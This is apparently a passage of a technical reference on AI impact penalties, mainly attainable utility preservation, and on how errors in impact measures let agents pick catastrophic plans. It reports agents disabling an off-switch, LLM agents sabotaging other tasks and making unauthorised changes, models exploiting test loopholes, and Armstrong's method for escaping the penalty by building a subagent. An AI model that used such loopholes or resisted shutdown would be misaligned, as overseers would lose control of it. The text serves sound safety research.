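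The discount factor, γ, also affects what the penalty measures. When γ is low, the prospects for each goal depend mainly on what is close to the agent, so Turner and colleagues' agent received a substantial penalty just for moving. When γ was very close to 1, the agent needed more experience to learn the prospects accurately. The best value in the crate level was about 0.996.

The agent has to learn these prospects, so errors in its estimates lead to errors in the penalty. For each goal, the penalty compares two learned values. If every value is within e of the true one, the difference can be wrong by up to 2e, and the sum over N goals by up to 2Ne. Turner and colleagues use this bound to prove that the penalty converges to its correct value as learning continues. Before then, thirty goals with errors of up to 0.1 could make the unscaled penalty wrong by as much as 6.

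Errors in the learned values favour inaction. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero, because it compares a learned value with itself, but a harmless action can be penalised. If the true value is 10 with or without the action, but the agent has learned 10.1 for acting and 9.8 for doing nothing, the penalty is 0.3 instead of zero. Errors for different goals can't cancel out, because the formula takes the absolute value of each difference before adding them. For a harmful action, the errors can make the penalty too large or too small.

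### One auxiliary goal in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife, whose levels have billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. The agent could move and create or destroy living cells next to it. It earned reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or removing red cells. The reward ignored the green patterns scattered around each level. The researchers scored side effects by how much the final green cells differed from what they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to the side-effect score.

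Learning the prospects for thirty random goals in levels this large would have taken far too much experience, so the researchers used only one goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers recorded what it saw. They then trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, to reduce each image to a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward, although nobody had chosen what it should represent. The agent spent a million steps learning its prospects for this reward, then 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

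The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty. It also compares AUP with a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting condition.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Simple penalty, relative to AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
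| Build patterns, with more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, with random new growth | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |

The simple penalty did well in the three tasks without random growth, where the number of changed cells closely tracked the damage to green patterns. In the task with random growth, many cells changed no matter what the agent did, and the agent usually wandered without earning anything. AUP let the agent complete all four tasks, but the agent still did a lot of damage, especially when its job was to remove red cells.

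How well the penalty worked depended on the auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues also tried a random formula applied to a shrunken image instead of the autoencoder. The penalty with this formula cut side effects by 48% in the levels with random growth but did little in the other tasks.

Adding auxiliary goals made the results worse, contrary to the gridworld findings. On the basic building task, the agent earned a reward of 30.9 with one goal, 29.6 with two, 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. With four goals, its side-effect score was 3.77, close to the 4.25 of an agent with no penalty, although it earned less than a third as much. The penalty averages over the goals, so adding goals doesn't automatically make it larger, and the researchers had no explanation for the worse results.

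Raising the weight didn't make the agent work more carefully either. Increasing λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the side-effect score from 2.19 to 0.99, but it also cut reward from 30.9 to 12.1, so the damage per unit of reward rose slightly. At λ = 5 the agent stopped moving. Wainwright and Eckersley had found a similar trade-off with simpler penalties when they introduced SafeLife. In one of their tasks, even mild penalties left the agent almost unable to find the exit and made it no safer.

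The main results come from agents tested on the same few levels they had trained on. When Turner and colleagues gave the agent a new level in every episode, AUP reduced side effects by 22%, compared with 48% for agents trained on eight levels. The AUP agent also earned about a fifth less reward than an agent with no penalty. Compressing each image to sixteen numbers instead of one removed this loss of reward and kept nearly all of the reduction in side effects.

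### Measuring the side effects of language-model agents

Overman and Bayati's version of AUP for language models replaces the learned prospects with overseers' ratings. If the overseers rate a harmful action almost the same as the cautious default, the penalty won't prevent the action unless λ is very large.

Several studies from 2026 measure side effects directly, and each needs a definition of a side effect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* compares every change an agent makes to emails, calendars and tickets with a list of changes that the user authorised. In about half of the runs with violations, the agent made a change visible outside the workspace. The test doesn't measure severity, so an unnecessary comment on an internal ticket and a confidential email to the wrong client would each count as one unauthorised change. This is reasonable for testing whether agents stay within their permissions,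 but an impact penalty based on the same count would have the same fault as the chemical plant's, because an agent could reduce its penalty by choosing one very harmful change over two trivial ones.

*VeriHarm-Bench* adds human judgement about each task. An outcome counts as unintended if the user didn't ask for it, a careful agent could have avoided it, and it violates normal expectations. For example, deleting a program's temporary files may be part of the job, but deleting unrelated files from the same folder is not. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) lists kinds of unintended change an agent might make through ordinary applications, such as sending private data to the wrong person or completing a purchase. Lists and case-by-case rules can capture what people care about, but designers must anticipate the harm, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

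*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks whether somebody else's work survives the agent's actions, so it doesn't need a list of harmful ones. In each of its 268 cases, an existing task is already using a resource, such as disk space or a meeting room, that the agent needs for a new task. Across 17 models, the agent completed its own task and caused the existing one to fail in 44.5% of runs. Asking the agent to avoid affecting existing work reduced this only to 38.2%.

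The agents deliberately interfered with the existing task in 57.1% of runs, so a measure based only on successful takeovers would miss many attempts. A measure could also miss temporary harm. In one run, a model paused another task's workers to free up processing power, described this as less destructive than the alternative, and resumed them later. A penalty on irreversible change would be very small here, even though the other task lost time.

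*RLVP*, which uses penalties in training, recommends applying them to specific bad actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command. It warns against penalising a lack of progress, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.

### Penalising only the final state

Some measurement errors don't affect the agent's choice. Under the distance-impact penalties of Griffin and colleagues, an agent that starts at the baseline is penalised only for its final state, and the total penalty after T steps is λγᵀ × d(final state). Griffin and colleagues also prove necessary and sufficient conditions for a misspecified penalty to leave the best behaviour unchanged, and bound the error when it doesn't.

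Under this formula, some errors are harmless. If a measure greatly exaggerates the impact of an open door, but the agent closes the door before the episode ends, the exaggeration doesn't affect the total. An error that adds the same amount to every possible final state also makes no difference, as long as all episodes have the same length.

Errors that differ between final states still matter. Poison from the chemical plant remains in the environment at the end, so a measure that counts only its mass will still favour the poisonous reaction. If the measure is wrong by at most e for every final state, each plan's score is wrong by at most λγᵀe. The plan the agent chooses then scores at most 2λγᵀe below the best plan when both are judged by the correct measure.

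A measure based only on the final state also omits harm that leaves no trace in that state. An agent that paused another task and then resumed it would receive no penalty if the measure didn't record the lost time.

Discounting weakens the penalty in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, a final impact of 10 counts as 8.2 after 20 steps but less than 0.07 after 500, while reward the agent collected early keeps its full value. If the episode never ends and the measure has a maximum, the total discounted penalty approaches zero whatever the agent does, so neither the penalty nor errors in the measure can change the best behaviour.

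## How small an error can make a catastrophic plan score best?

Small errors in a measure can lower the agent's penalised score only slightly, as in the bound for final-state penalties, but they can still lead the agent to do far more damage. When two plans have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can make the agent switch to the one with many times the impact.

### Small changes in score, large changes in behaviour

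If every impact figure is within ε of its correct value, every plan's score is within λε of its correct value, because the penalty multiplies impact by λ. The best available score is therefore also off by at most λε. For example, if the best plan's correct score is 10, its measured score is at least 10 − λε. No plan's measured score can be above 10 + λε, because no plan's correct score is above 10.

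The real impact of the chosen plan has no such limit. If we multiply the task rewards in the three-plan example by 3.9 and keep λ at 2, the careful plan should score 23.4 − 2 = 21.4 and the drastic plan 46.8 − 26 = 20.8. But if the measure gives the drastic plan an impact of 12.6 instead of 13, that plan scores 46.8 − 25.2 = 21.6, and the robot tears up the street. This 3% error raises the best available score by 0.2 and the real impact of the chosen plan from 1 to 13.

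The robot has lost only 0.6 by the correct score, because at this weight the extra reward of 23.4 almost makes up for the extra damage. A designer who really valued reward and damage at that rate would hardly mind, but the drastic plan represents a catastrophe, which the designer wanted to prevent even if that meant giving up a large reward.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a general version of this contrast for reinforcement learning. If two reward functions never differ by more than δ at any step, their action values never differ by more than δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of λε in the penalty at every step can therefore change an action value by up to 100λε. If every situation has a single best action, and still does after any small change to the reward, a small enough change has little effect on behaviour. But if two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward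 can make the agent switch. Xu constructs such a change by adding a tiny bonus to the value of one of the tied actions and working backwards to a reward function that produces the new values.

Xu also proves that rewarding the agent for some randomness removes the jump, because the probability of each action then changes smoothly with its value. But the agent then sometimes picks plans that don't score best. If the drain robot chose plans with probabilities proportional to e^score, it would tear up the street 35% of the time with the correct figures above and 55% of the time with the mistaken figure.

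### The margin that keeps the choice unchanged

*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that an agent's choice stays the same if every action value is off by at most some amount and the best action leads by more than twice that amount. For an impact penalty, that amount is λε, so the agent will still choose an acceptable plan that leads by more than 2λε.

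The proof considers the worst case, in which the measure overstates the acceptable plan's impact by ε and understates the catastrophic plan's impact by ε. The acceptable plan loses λε and the catastrophic plan gains λε, so the margin shrinks by 2λε. If it was larger than that to begin with, the acceptable plan still scores higher. (This rule is for weighted sums, and objectives in a strict order of priority need different bounds.)

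In the three-plan example with rewards multiplied by k and λ = 2, the careful plan's margin over the drastic one is

(6k − 2) − (12k − 26) = 24 − 6k

If the measure understates the drastic plan's impact, that plan's score rises by 2 for each unit of error. The drastic plan therefore wins once the error exceeds 12 − 3k, which is half the margin. If the measure can also overstate the careful plan's impact by the same amount, the error in each only has to exceed half that threshold.

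| k | Margin | Tolerance if only the drastic figure is wrong | Tolerance if both figures may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 1, the measure could give the drastic plan an impact of 5 instead of 13 and the robot would still clear the drain carefully. At k = 3, a measured impact of 9.9 is low enough to make it tear up the street. As rewards grow, smaller measurement errors are enough to make the drastic plan win, well before rewards are large enough for it to win with correct figures. Suppose a designer tests the robot at k = 1 with a measure that understates the drastic plan's impact by 5. The robot clears the drain carefully in the tests, but with the same measure it would tear up the street once k exceeds about 2.3.

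If the designer raises λ in proportion to the rewards, the tolerance stays at 9. Raising λ further helps less and less, because λ multiplies the error as well as the impact. At k = 1, the tolerance for understating the drastic plan's impact is 12 − 6/λ, which is 9 at λ = 2 and 10.8 at λ = 5. The tolerance can never exceed 12, because an error larger than 12 makes the drastic plan's measured impact lower than the careful plan's.

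A higher weight also means that a smaller overestimate of the careful plan's impact will make the robot prefer to idle. The overestimate has to exceed 2 at λ = 2, but only 0.2 at λ = 5.

### A guarantee against every harmful action

These calculations require the designer to know the careful plan's score. Overman and Bayati give a guarantee that doesn't, because it compares each harmful action with the cautious default. Let B be the most that any action can gain over the default in the main model's rating, and let κ be the smallest penalty on any harmful action. A harmful action can then beat the default by at most

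B − λκ

This is zero or less when λ is at least B/κ. The system chooses the default in a tie, so at any such weight it never takes a harmful action.

For the drain robot, the default is idling, B is 12 and κ is 13, so the guarantee requires a weight of about 0.92, which is the switching weight between the idle and drastic plans. This weight is higher than the 0.5 that is enough while the careful plan is available, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that plan. But growth in reward raises B. At λ = 2, the guarantee no longer holds once k exceeds about 2.2, even if the impact figures are correct.

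Errors in the overseers' ratings raise the weight that the guarantee needs. Let κ* be the smallest penalty that a harmful action would receive if every rating were correct. Let σ be the sum of the largest errors that the individual overseers can make. As with AUP's learned values, both of the ratings being compared may be wrong, so the total penalty can be too small by up to 2σ and the safe weight becomes

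B / (κ* − 2σ)

The formula works only if κ* is greater than 2σ. With B = 10 and κ* = 5, it gives the following weights:

| Total rating error σ | Smallest guaranteed penalty | Safe weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 50 |
| 2.5 | 0 | No guarantee |

As σ rises from 2 to 2.4, the safe weight λ rises fivefold. At σ = 2.5, the errors could cancel the whole penalty on a harmful action, and raising λ can't help because it would multiply a penalty of zero. The rising weight may make the system useless before σ reaches 2.5. At a weight of 10, a harmless action that gains 6 over the default and has a penalty of 1 scores −4, so the system chooses the default.

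The formula can be too pessimistic, because it treats all rating errors as if they could reduce the penalty. Suppose ten overseers are each wrong by up to 0.25, so σ is 2.5. If each should see a difference of 0.5 between a harmful action and the default, the errors can hide all ten differences and reduce the penalty to zero. But if one overseer should see a difference of 5 and the other nine should see none, the penalty can't fall below 4.5, because it adds up absolute differences and the nine overseers' errors can only increase it. The formula offers no guarantee in either case, although a weight of about 2.2 would be enough in the second.

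Overman and Bayati also cover harm that varies in degree. If harm runs from 0 to 1 and the penalty on every action is at least c times its harm, a weight of B/(c × h) rules out every action with harm of h or more. With B = 10 and c = 5, ruling out harm of 0.5 or more takes a weight of 4, and ruling out harm of 0.1 or more takes 20. The most harmful actions therefore need the smallest weight to rule out, provided that the penalty keeps growing with the harm, which the relative reachability penalty in the ten-vase example barely does.

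All these conditions must hold for every harmful action the system might consider, including ones nobody has thought of, so a designer can't establish κ* or σ by checking a sample of actions and finding that the ratings are usually accurate. The same paper describes a controller that adjusts λ during use, but its guarantee limits the long-run rate of harm and is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

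### Why a small average error isn't enough

Suppose an agent compares 10,000 plans, and the impact measure is correct for every plan except one drastic one, which it scores as 3 instead of 13. The average error is 0.001, and a test on 100 plans picked at random has only a 1% chance of including that plan. But with the original rewards and λ = 2, the drastic plan scores 12 − 6 = 6. If the next-best plan is the careful one, with a score of 4, the agent chooses the drastic plan every time.

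This can happen even if the agent doesn't know that the figure is wrong. Understating a plan's impact raises its score, so the plan an agent chooses is more likely than a typical plan to have an understated impact. This bias remains even if the errors are random and average out to zero. Suppose there are 1,000 variants of the drastic plan, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance that the measure understates its impact by more than 9. The chance that at least one variant outscores the careful plan is then 63%.

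Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a theorem about this gap between average error and the quality of what the system chooses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N candidate answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Let r be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the language model's usual answers, which means the square root of the average squared error. With enough candidates, the loss compared with a good way of answering is at most roughly the sum of two terms. One term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows in proportion to

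√N × r

The second term arises because choosing from N candidates makes any particular answer at most N times as likely as in a single draw. The average squared error on chosen answers can therefore be up to N times the average on answers from a single draw, and taking the square root gives √N × r. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows at about this rate, so a small average error can't provide a much better guarantee for best-of-N.

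The same argument applies to an agent choosing among N plans by penalised score. If the impact figures have a root-mean-square error of r, the penalised scores have a root-mean-square error of λr. In the example with 10,000 plans, the root-mean-square error in impact is 0.1. Multiplying it by √10,000 = 100 gives 10, which is exactly the error in the chosen plan's impact figure.

Huang and colleagues observed the effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As they increased the number of candidates, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores for the chosen answers stayed high. They propose using the χ² divergence to limit how far the choice departs from the language model's usual answers. This method's guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of candidates grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a simpler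 method that also stays close to the usual answers, on the grounds that high scores for unusual answers are more likely to come from the reward model's errors.

Staying close to usual behaviour does not always keep the loss small, though. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method in their setting, there are cases in which the loss is at least a quarter of √C × r, where C measures how far the good way of answering departs from the language model's usual one. C can be large when good answers are rare, so a small average error is least reassuring when the designer wants the agent to find an unusual solution.

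### Underestimates in learning agents

An agent that learns its own estimates of cost or impact can come to favour plans whose cost or impact it underestimates. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested SAC-Lag, a learning algorithm that subtracts a weighted safety cost from the reward. The agent severely underestimated the cost of its behaviour and did poorly at keeping that cost within the limit. The error can build up because the agent prefers actions with low estimated costs, then uses those estimates to learn the cost of earlier actions. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also identifies underestimated cost as a key cause of safety violations during training. Its method stores unsafe states and adds extra cost to states like them.

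Another remedy is to use a deliberately high estimate. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several networks to estimate the cost and takes their average plus a multiple of their spread. If estimates of the drastic plan's impact averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 5, adding two standard deviations would give 13, the correct figure. The agent then treats fewer behaviours as safe, so it may rule out harmless ones that the networks disagree about. The method also gives little protection if all the networks make the same mistake, since their spread is then small.

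### Checking the plans that an agent might choose

If errors matter most on the plans that score best, designers should check the measure on those plans. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) examines which outputs people should check when a language model trains against a judge, an automated scorer that stands in for human reviewers. People can check only a few outputs, and they use the results to correct the judge before training.

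In a simplified example, a language model gives a bad answer 1% of the time. Good answers are worth 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge gives bad answers a score of 1. The judge's average squared error is only 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where β is the strength of the training. After training at β = 10, the model gives bad answers 99.6% of the time.

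Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the loss from training against an imperfect judge is at most

(β/2) × C × V

In this formula, V is the variance of the judge's error over the pool of outputs from which people choose some to check. C is the largest factor by which training could make an output more common than it was in that pool. If people check only typical outputs, V may be tiny while C is enormous. As with impact figures, adding the same amount to every score does no harm, because it leaves V unchanged.

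They therefore propose checking more of the outputs that training might favour. Their method, envelope sampling, starts from what the model would produce after training against the uncorrected judge and gives extra weight to outputs that would still be rare. They tested it on trivia questions where the user had said they believed a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Training against the uncorrected judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 checks on typical answers, the error rate was still above 33%, but with 256 checks chosen by envelope sampling, it fell to 2.1%.

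This task allowed only two answers to each question, so the researchers could calculate the effect of training exactly. They also trained a model to write clinical notes, with a judge that rewarded notes for including vital signs such as blood pressure. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. Training raised that share to 19.8% when the researchers corrected the judge using eight typical notes, but lowered it to 1.0% when they used eight notes from envelope sampling. The researchers used another AI model instead of physicians as the standard of quality, so errors that both models shared could have gone unnoticed.

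The designer of an impact penalty could apply the same idea by first checking the impact figures of the plans that would score best under the current measure. For the drain robot, this would mean checking the drastic plan before thousands of ordinary ways to clear a drain. The guarantee behind envelope sampling assumes that the judge's scores are close to the true ones in a specific mathematical sense, which the researchers say designers typically can't verify. A plan could still escape the checks if the measure understates its impact by far more than the designer thought possible.

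## Can greater capability make a catastrophic plan the best-scoring one?

A designer who checks the plans that score best under the current measure is checking only plans the agent has now. A more capable agent may get more reward from a plan it already had, or find a plan that nobody checked. Either change can make a catastrophic plan score highest, even if the designer doesn't change the reward function or λ.

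### Three routes to the same outcome

The table starts from the three-plan example at λ = 2 and makes one change at a time.

| What changes | Careful plan | Best catastrophic plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 − 2 = 4 | 12 − 26 = −14 |
| The drastic plan's reward rises to 32 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 32 − 26 = 6 |
| The robot finds a plan whose impact the measure understates | 6 − 2 = 4 | 12 − 6 = 6 |
| Every impact figure shrinks to a fifth | 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 | 12 − 5.2 = 6.8 |

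**A larger payoff.** A stronger robot may earn far more reward for rebuilding the street but no more for clearing one drain. The drastic plan scores best once its reward exceeds 30. If all rewards grew together, the whole safe range would move up, and a higher λ would restore the careful plan. Here only the drastic plan's reward grows, so the bottom of the range rises while the top stays at 6. The two meet when that reward reaches 78, and from then on no λ makes the robot choose the careful plan.

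Suppose the robot learns to flush the blockage into the foundations of nearby houses. This plan earns 12 and has a true impact of 13, but the measure records only 3 because it doesn't cover the foundations. The measure always had this gap, but tests on a weaker robot couldn't reveal it because that robot had no plan that used it. A weight between 3 and 6 would still favour the careful plan, but a designer whose tests had gone well would have no reason to raise λ. If the measured impact were 2 or less, no weight would favour the careful plan.

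If the formula divides impact by a quantity that grows with the agent's abilities, the penalty can shrink even when the plans and their effects stay the same. Dividing every impact figure by five has the same effect as cutting λ from 2 to 0.4. The drastic plan ties when the figures fall to a quarter of their original size. AUP's scaling term can cause this shrinkage, and Turner tried to fix the problem in 2020.

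### Five versions of the AUP formula

Turner considered an agent so capable that it could instantly work out the best plan for any reward function. He wanted to stop it from gaining power, on the conjecture that badly specified goals lead to catastrophe mainly by giving agents a reason to take power from people. If that is right, a penalty on gaining power should remove the reason for most catastrophes, even if the penalty contains no information about human values.

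The first version is ordinary AUP with a single auxiliary goal, such as a reward of 1 for every step the agent remains switched on:

λ × |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, no-op)| / Q_aux(s, no-op)

An agent's ability to stay switched on is a fair stand-in for its power, since an agent that gathers resources or avoids shutdown can usually survive longer. But a very capable agent could raise its power without raising the measure. In Turner's example, the agent builds a machine to watch it. If the agent ever starts to pursue survival for its own sake, the machine limits its survival to what it would have been anyway. The agent's measured ability to survive therefore stays constant, while it can gain as much power for its real task as it likes.

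The second version closes this loophole by using the task reward itself as the auxiliary goal:

λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)| / Q(s, no-op)

Turner reasoned that an agent gains power in order to earn more task reward, so the penalty should apply specifically to its ability to earn that reward. However, Q includes the reward for the current step, so this version also penalises the agent for doing its task.

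The third version leaves out the current reward. Write V(s) for the most task reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, and V_next(a) for the value it can expect to have one step after action a. The penalty becomes

λ × |V_next(a) − V_next(no-op)| / Q(s, no-op)

Now the agent can collect immediate reward without a penalty, as long as its prospects don't change. But the denominator is still wrong for a powerful agent, because it grows with the agent's prospects. An action that adds 10 to the agent's prospects gives a ratio of 0.5 if they were 20, but only 0.01 if they were 1,000.

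Turner thought the last gains in reward were also the most dangerous. On a scale where 1 is the most reward the agent could get, it might go from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power away from people. If we ignore discounting, the third version penalises the first gain by 0.4λ/0.5 = 0.8λ and the second by 0.09λ/0.9 = 0.1λ, so the more dangerous gain gets one-eighth of the penalty.

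The fourth version therefore divides by how much the agent loses by doing nothing for one step:

λ × |V_next(a) − V_next(no-op)| / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

If 0.99 is the best the agent can reach from 0.9, the denominator is 0.09 and the penalty for that gain is the full λ, so already being powerful no longer reduces the agent's penalty.

The fifth version counts only gains:

λ × max(V_next(a) − V_next(no-op), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

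Turner left losses out of the penalty because a cautious plan often lowers the agent's own prospects. An agent shouldn't incur a penalty for using up a one-off opportunity or passing over the highest-reward course. The original AUP needed to count losses because losing the ability to achieve arbitrary auxiliary goals was a sign of damage, but the only goal in this formula is the agent's own.

Turner suggested that if this version left a large enough buffer between reasonable plans and catastrophes, the designer could safely lower λ from a high value until the agent did something useful. But Turner left open whether the formula would produce moderate plans in a rich environment and wrote that nobody should put it into a superhuman system yet.

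### The off-switch test

Turner tried the fifth and final version in Correction, the gridworld where the agent can reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch. With this version, the agent disables the switch only at λ up to 0.125, compared with any λ up to 1 with the first version.

In the first version, nearly all of the penalty comes when the agent finishes the level, whereas in the fifth, finishing adds no penalty and the steps leading up to it do. Disabling the switch now rather than one step later improves the agent's prospects only slightly, but the loss from waiting a step is equally small. The ratio of the two is about 1, so the penalty is about λ.

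However, an ordinary step towards the goal has the same ratio. Suppose the goal is n steps away and only the last step earns the reward of 1. Each earlier step adds about λ to the penalty, so finishing is worthwhile only if λ is below 1/(n − 1). A nine-step route would give a threshold of 1/8, or 0.125, which is Turner's figure. By this arithmetic, an agent in a level of the same length with no off-switch would also stop pursuing the goal above that threshold. The lower figure shows that the penalty now applies to avoiding shutdown, but not that the agent can tell this apart from doing its job.

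### Idling or maximising

Krakovna objected that the revised penalty would probably make the agent either do nothing or maximise its reward, depending on λ. She credited the point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. The task reward and the penalty depend on the same quantity, so plans that earn more have proportionally larger penalties.

Suppose the robot in the drain example must start one of its plans now or lose the chance, and all the reward arrives later. Starting the careful plan raises its prospects by 6, and starting the drastic plan raises them by 12. The fifth version divides both gains by the best available gain, 12, which gives impacts of 0.5 and 1. The scores are then 6 − 0.5λ and 12 − λ, so the drastic plan's score is always twice the careful plan's. The robot tears up the street if λ is below 12 and does nothing if λ is above 12.

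This result depends on the robot having only one chance to start the drastic plan. If it could start the plan just as well at the next step, committing to careful work would lower its prospects compared with waiting, and the fifth version doesn't penalise losses. The careful plan would then score about 6 and the drastic plan about 12 − λ, so the robot would work carefully at any weight λ above 6. These calculations come from the formula, not from an experiment. They suggest that the problem Krakovna raises is a serious risk, but one that depends on the task.

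Shah's deeper complaint was that "optimise this without becoming more able to optimise it" had no clear meaning. Nearly everything an agent does towards a distant goal makes it better placed to reach that goal, so the closest reading is that the agent should take whatever reward is available immediately, which would make it of little use. Turner answered with the example of a factory manager who is told to make many paperclips this month but not to expand production. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent breakdowns. Shah replied that this is clear only because people already know what expanding production means, and asked whether it would cover repairing machines, making staff work longer hours or finding better steel. Turner called these good questions but still thought the distinction was real.

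Another commenter pointed out that an agent could exploit the new denominator, because the penalty for a moderately good action shrinks when an extremely good one is available. If the best possible gain is 1,000, a gain of 10 has a penalty of only 0.01λ. An agent might create such an opportunity so that it could gain a smaller but still dangerous amount of power with little penalty. Turner replied that the designer can limit rewards to between 0 and 1, and that reasonable plans probably earn at least a fifth of the maximum, which would keep the ratio within bounds.

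Krakovna also argued that catastrophes don't require power. An AI that designs new viruses might let one escape and cause a pandemic. If the pandemic didn't improve its ability to design viruses, the revised penalty would be zero, even though the same penalty would discourage the AI from reading biology textbooks. Turner accepted that the formula wouldn't prevent ordinary side effects, and said it was meant for a superhuman agent that had already learned to avoid obvious damage while people were watching. Krakovna proposed a test with three possible outcomes: the agent puts a strawberry on a plate, does so while taking over the world, or does nothing. A successful penalty would produce the first outcome at some λ, instead of switching straight between the other two as λ changes.

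### An agent that builds another agent

A penalty on the agent's own abilities has a more basic weakness if the agent can build a subagent, a second system that acts for it. Stuart Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* explains that a subagent pursuing the task reward can become very powerful without raising the penalty, because the formula measures only what the original agent could achieve.

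The penalty could still apply while the agent was building the subagent, so Armstrong described a way to avoid that too, which Turner credited to a commenter called Ofer. Suppose construction takes ten steps. If the agent finishes on time, the subagent spends step 10 holding the agent back and starts work at step 11. If the agent pauses once and finishes a step late, the subagent starts work immediately, also at step 11. Pausing therefore doesn't change the agent's expected reward. At every step of construction, V_next is the same for building as for doing nothing, so the penalty is zero.

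Once the subagent is running, the original agent does nothing. Its action is identical to the no-op, so the penalty stays at zero permanently while the subagent maximises the task reward.

Turner at first thought that using the task reward as the auxiliary goal ruled this out, because a subagent that held the agent's prospects constant would also seem to stop the agent from earning more reward. Armstrong replied that the subagent only has to restrict the original agent until all its actions lead to the same result, and can then pursue the reward itself. More generally, an agent can defeat the penalty if it can place arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions. Turner largely agreed, and later thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem had no clean solution.

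Changing the baseline helps only with some penalties. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) collects the arguments. When the baseline is inaction from the previous step, a subagent can cancel every kind of penalty the paper considers. When the baseline is inaction from the start, a penalty that makes an agent preserve an ability still works, but one meant to stop it from gaining an ability mostly doesn't. *Appendix* suggests that a powerful subagent could get around the penalty simply by standing ready to act if the original agent asked. The agent never asks, but its ability to ask is enough to set its measured prospects at the required level.

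The small gridworld agents in the AUP experiments couldn't build anything, but an agent that can write software and run other agents could build a subagent. The subagent is therefore an example of the second route, in which greater capability allows a new plan whose impact the penalty understates. Better estimates of the agent's prospects wouldn't correct this, because the understatement comes from how the penalty is defined.

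### A sudden change in simulated traffic

If the drastic plan's reward rises from 29 to 31, the robot's real impact jumps from 1 to 13. A gradual improvement in ability could therefore change behavior abruptly. The experiments on this question test wrong rewards in general, not impact penalties, so they can show whether such jumps occur but not how often an impact penalty would fail.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic study of faulty rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine such rewards in four simulations, covering road traffic, a COVID response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each faulty reward, then scored the networks' behaviour with the correct one. In five of the nine cases, larger networks scored worse on the correct reward. In four of those five, the score fell suddenly as network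 size increased, with a change in behaviour that they called a phase transition.

In one traffic simulation, a neural network controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car permanently on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to make room. It also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never arrived. Every network could have stopped the car, but only the larger ones learned that doing so increased the reward.

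Four of the nine rewards had the right components in the wrong proportions, which is close to what this reference calls miscalibration. Only one of these four led to worse results as networks grew, compared with four of the five rewards that measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places. This fits the view that an error in a weight is less dangerous than an error in a measure, but nine cases are too few to establish it. The difference between the two groups isn't clear-cut either. In the Atari game, a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement caused no decline as networks grew, but longer training on it eventually lowered the correct score.

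Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. They concluded that extending a trend from weaker systems can't by itself show that a stronger one will be safe.

### Larger language models

Recent studies of language models find the same kind of change in some settings and the reverse in others. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with a test program that had three loopholes. For example, a model could return an object that counts as equal to any correct answer. By the end of training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) exploited the loopholes in 8% of its answers, compared with 48% for a model with 7 billion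 and 65% for one with 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues call this a threshold, but they had no model between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the results would also fit a steep, steady rise.

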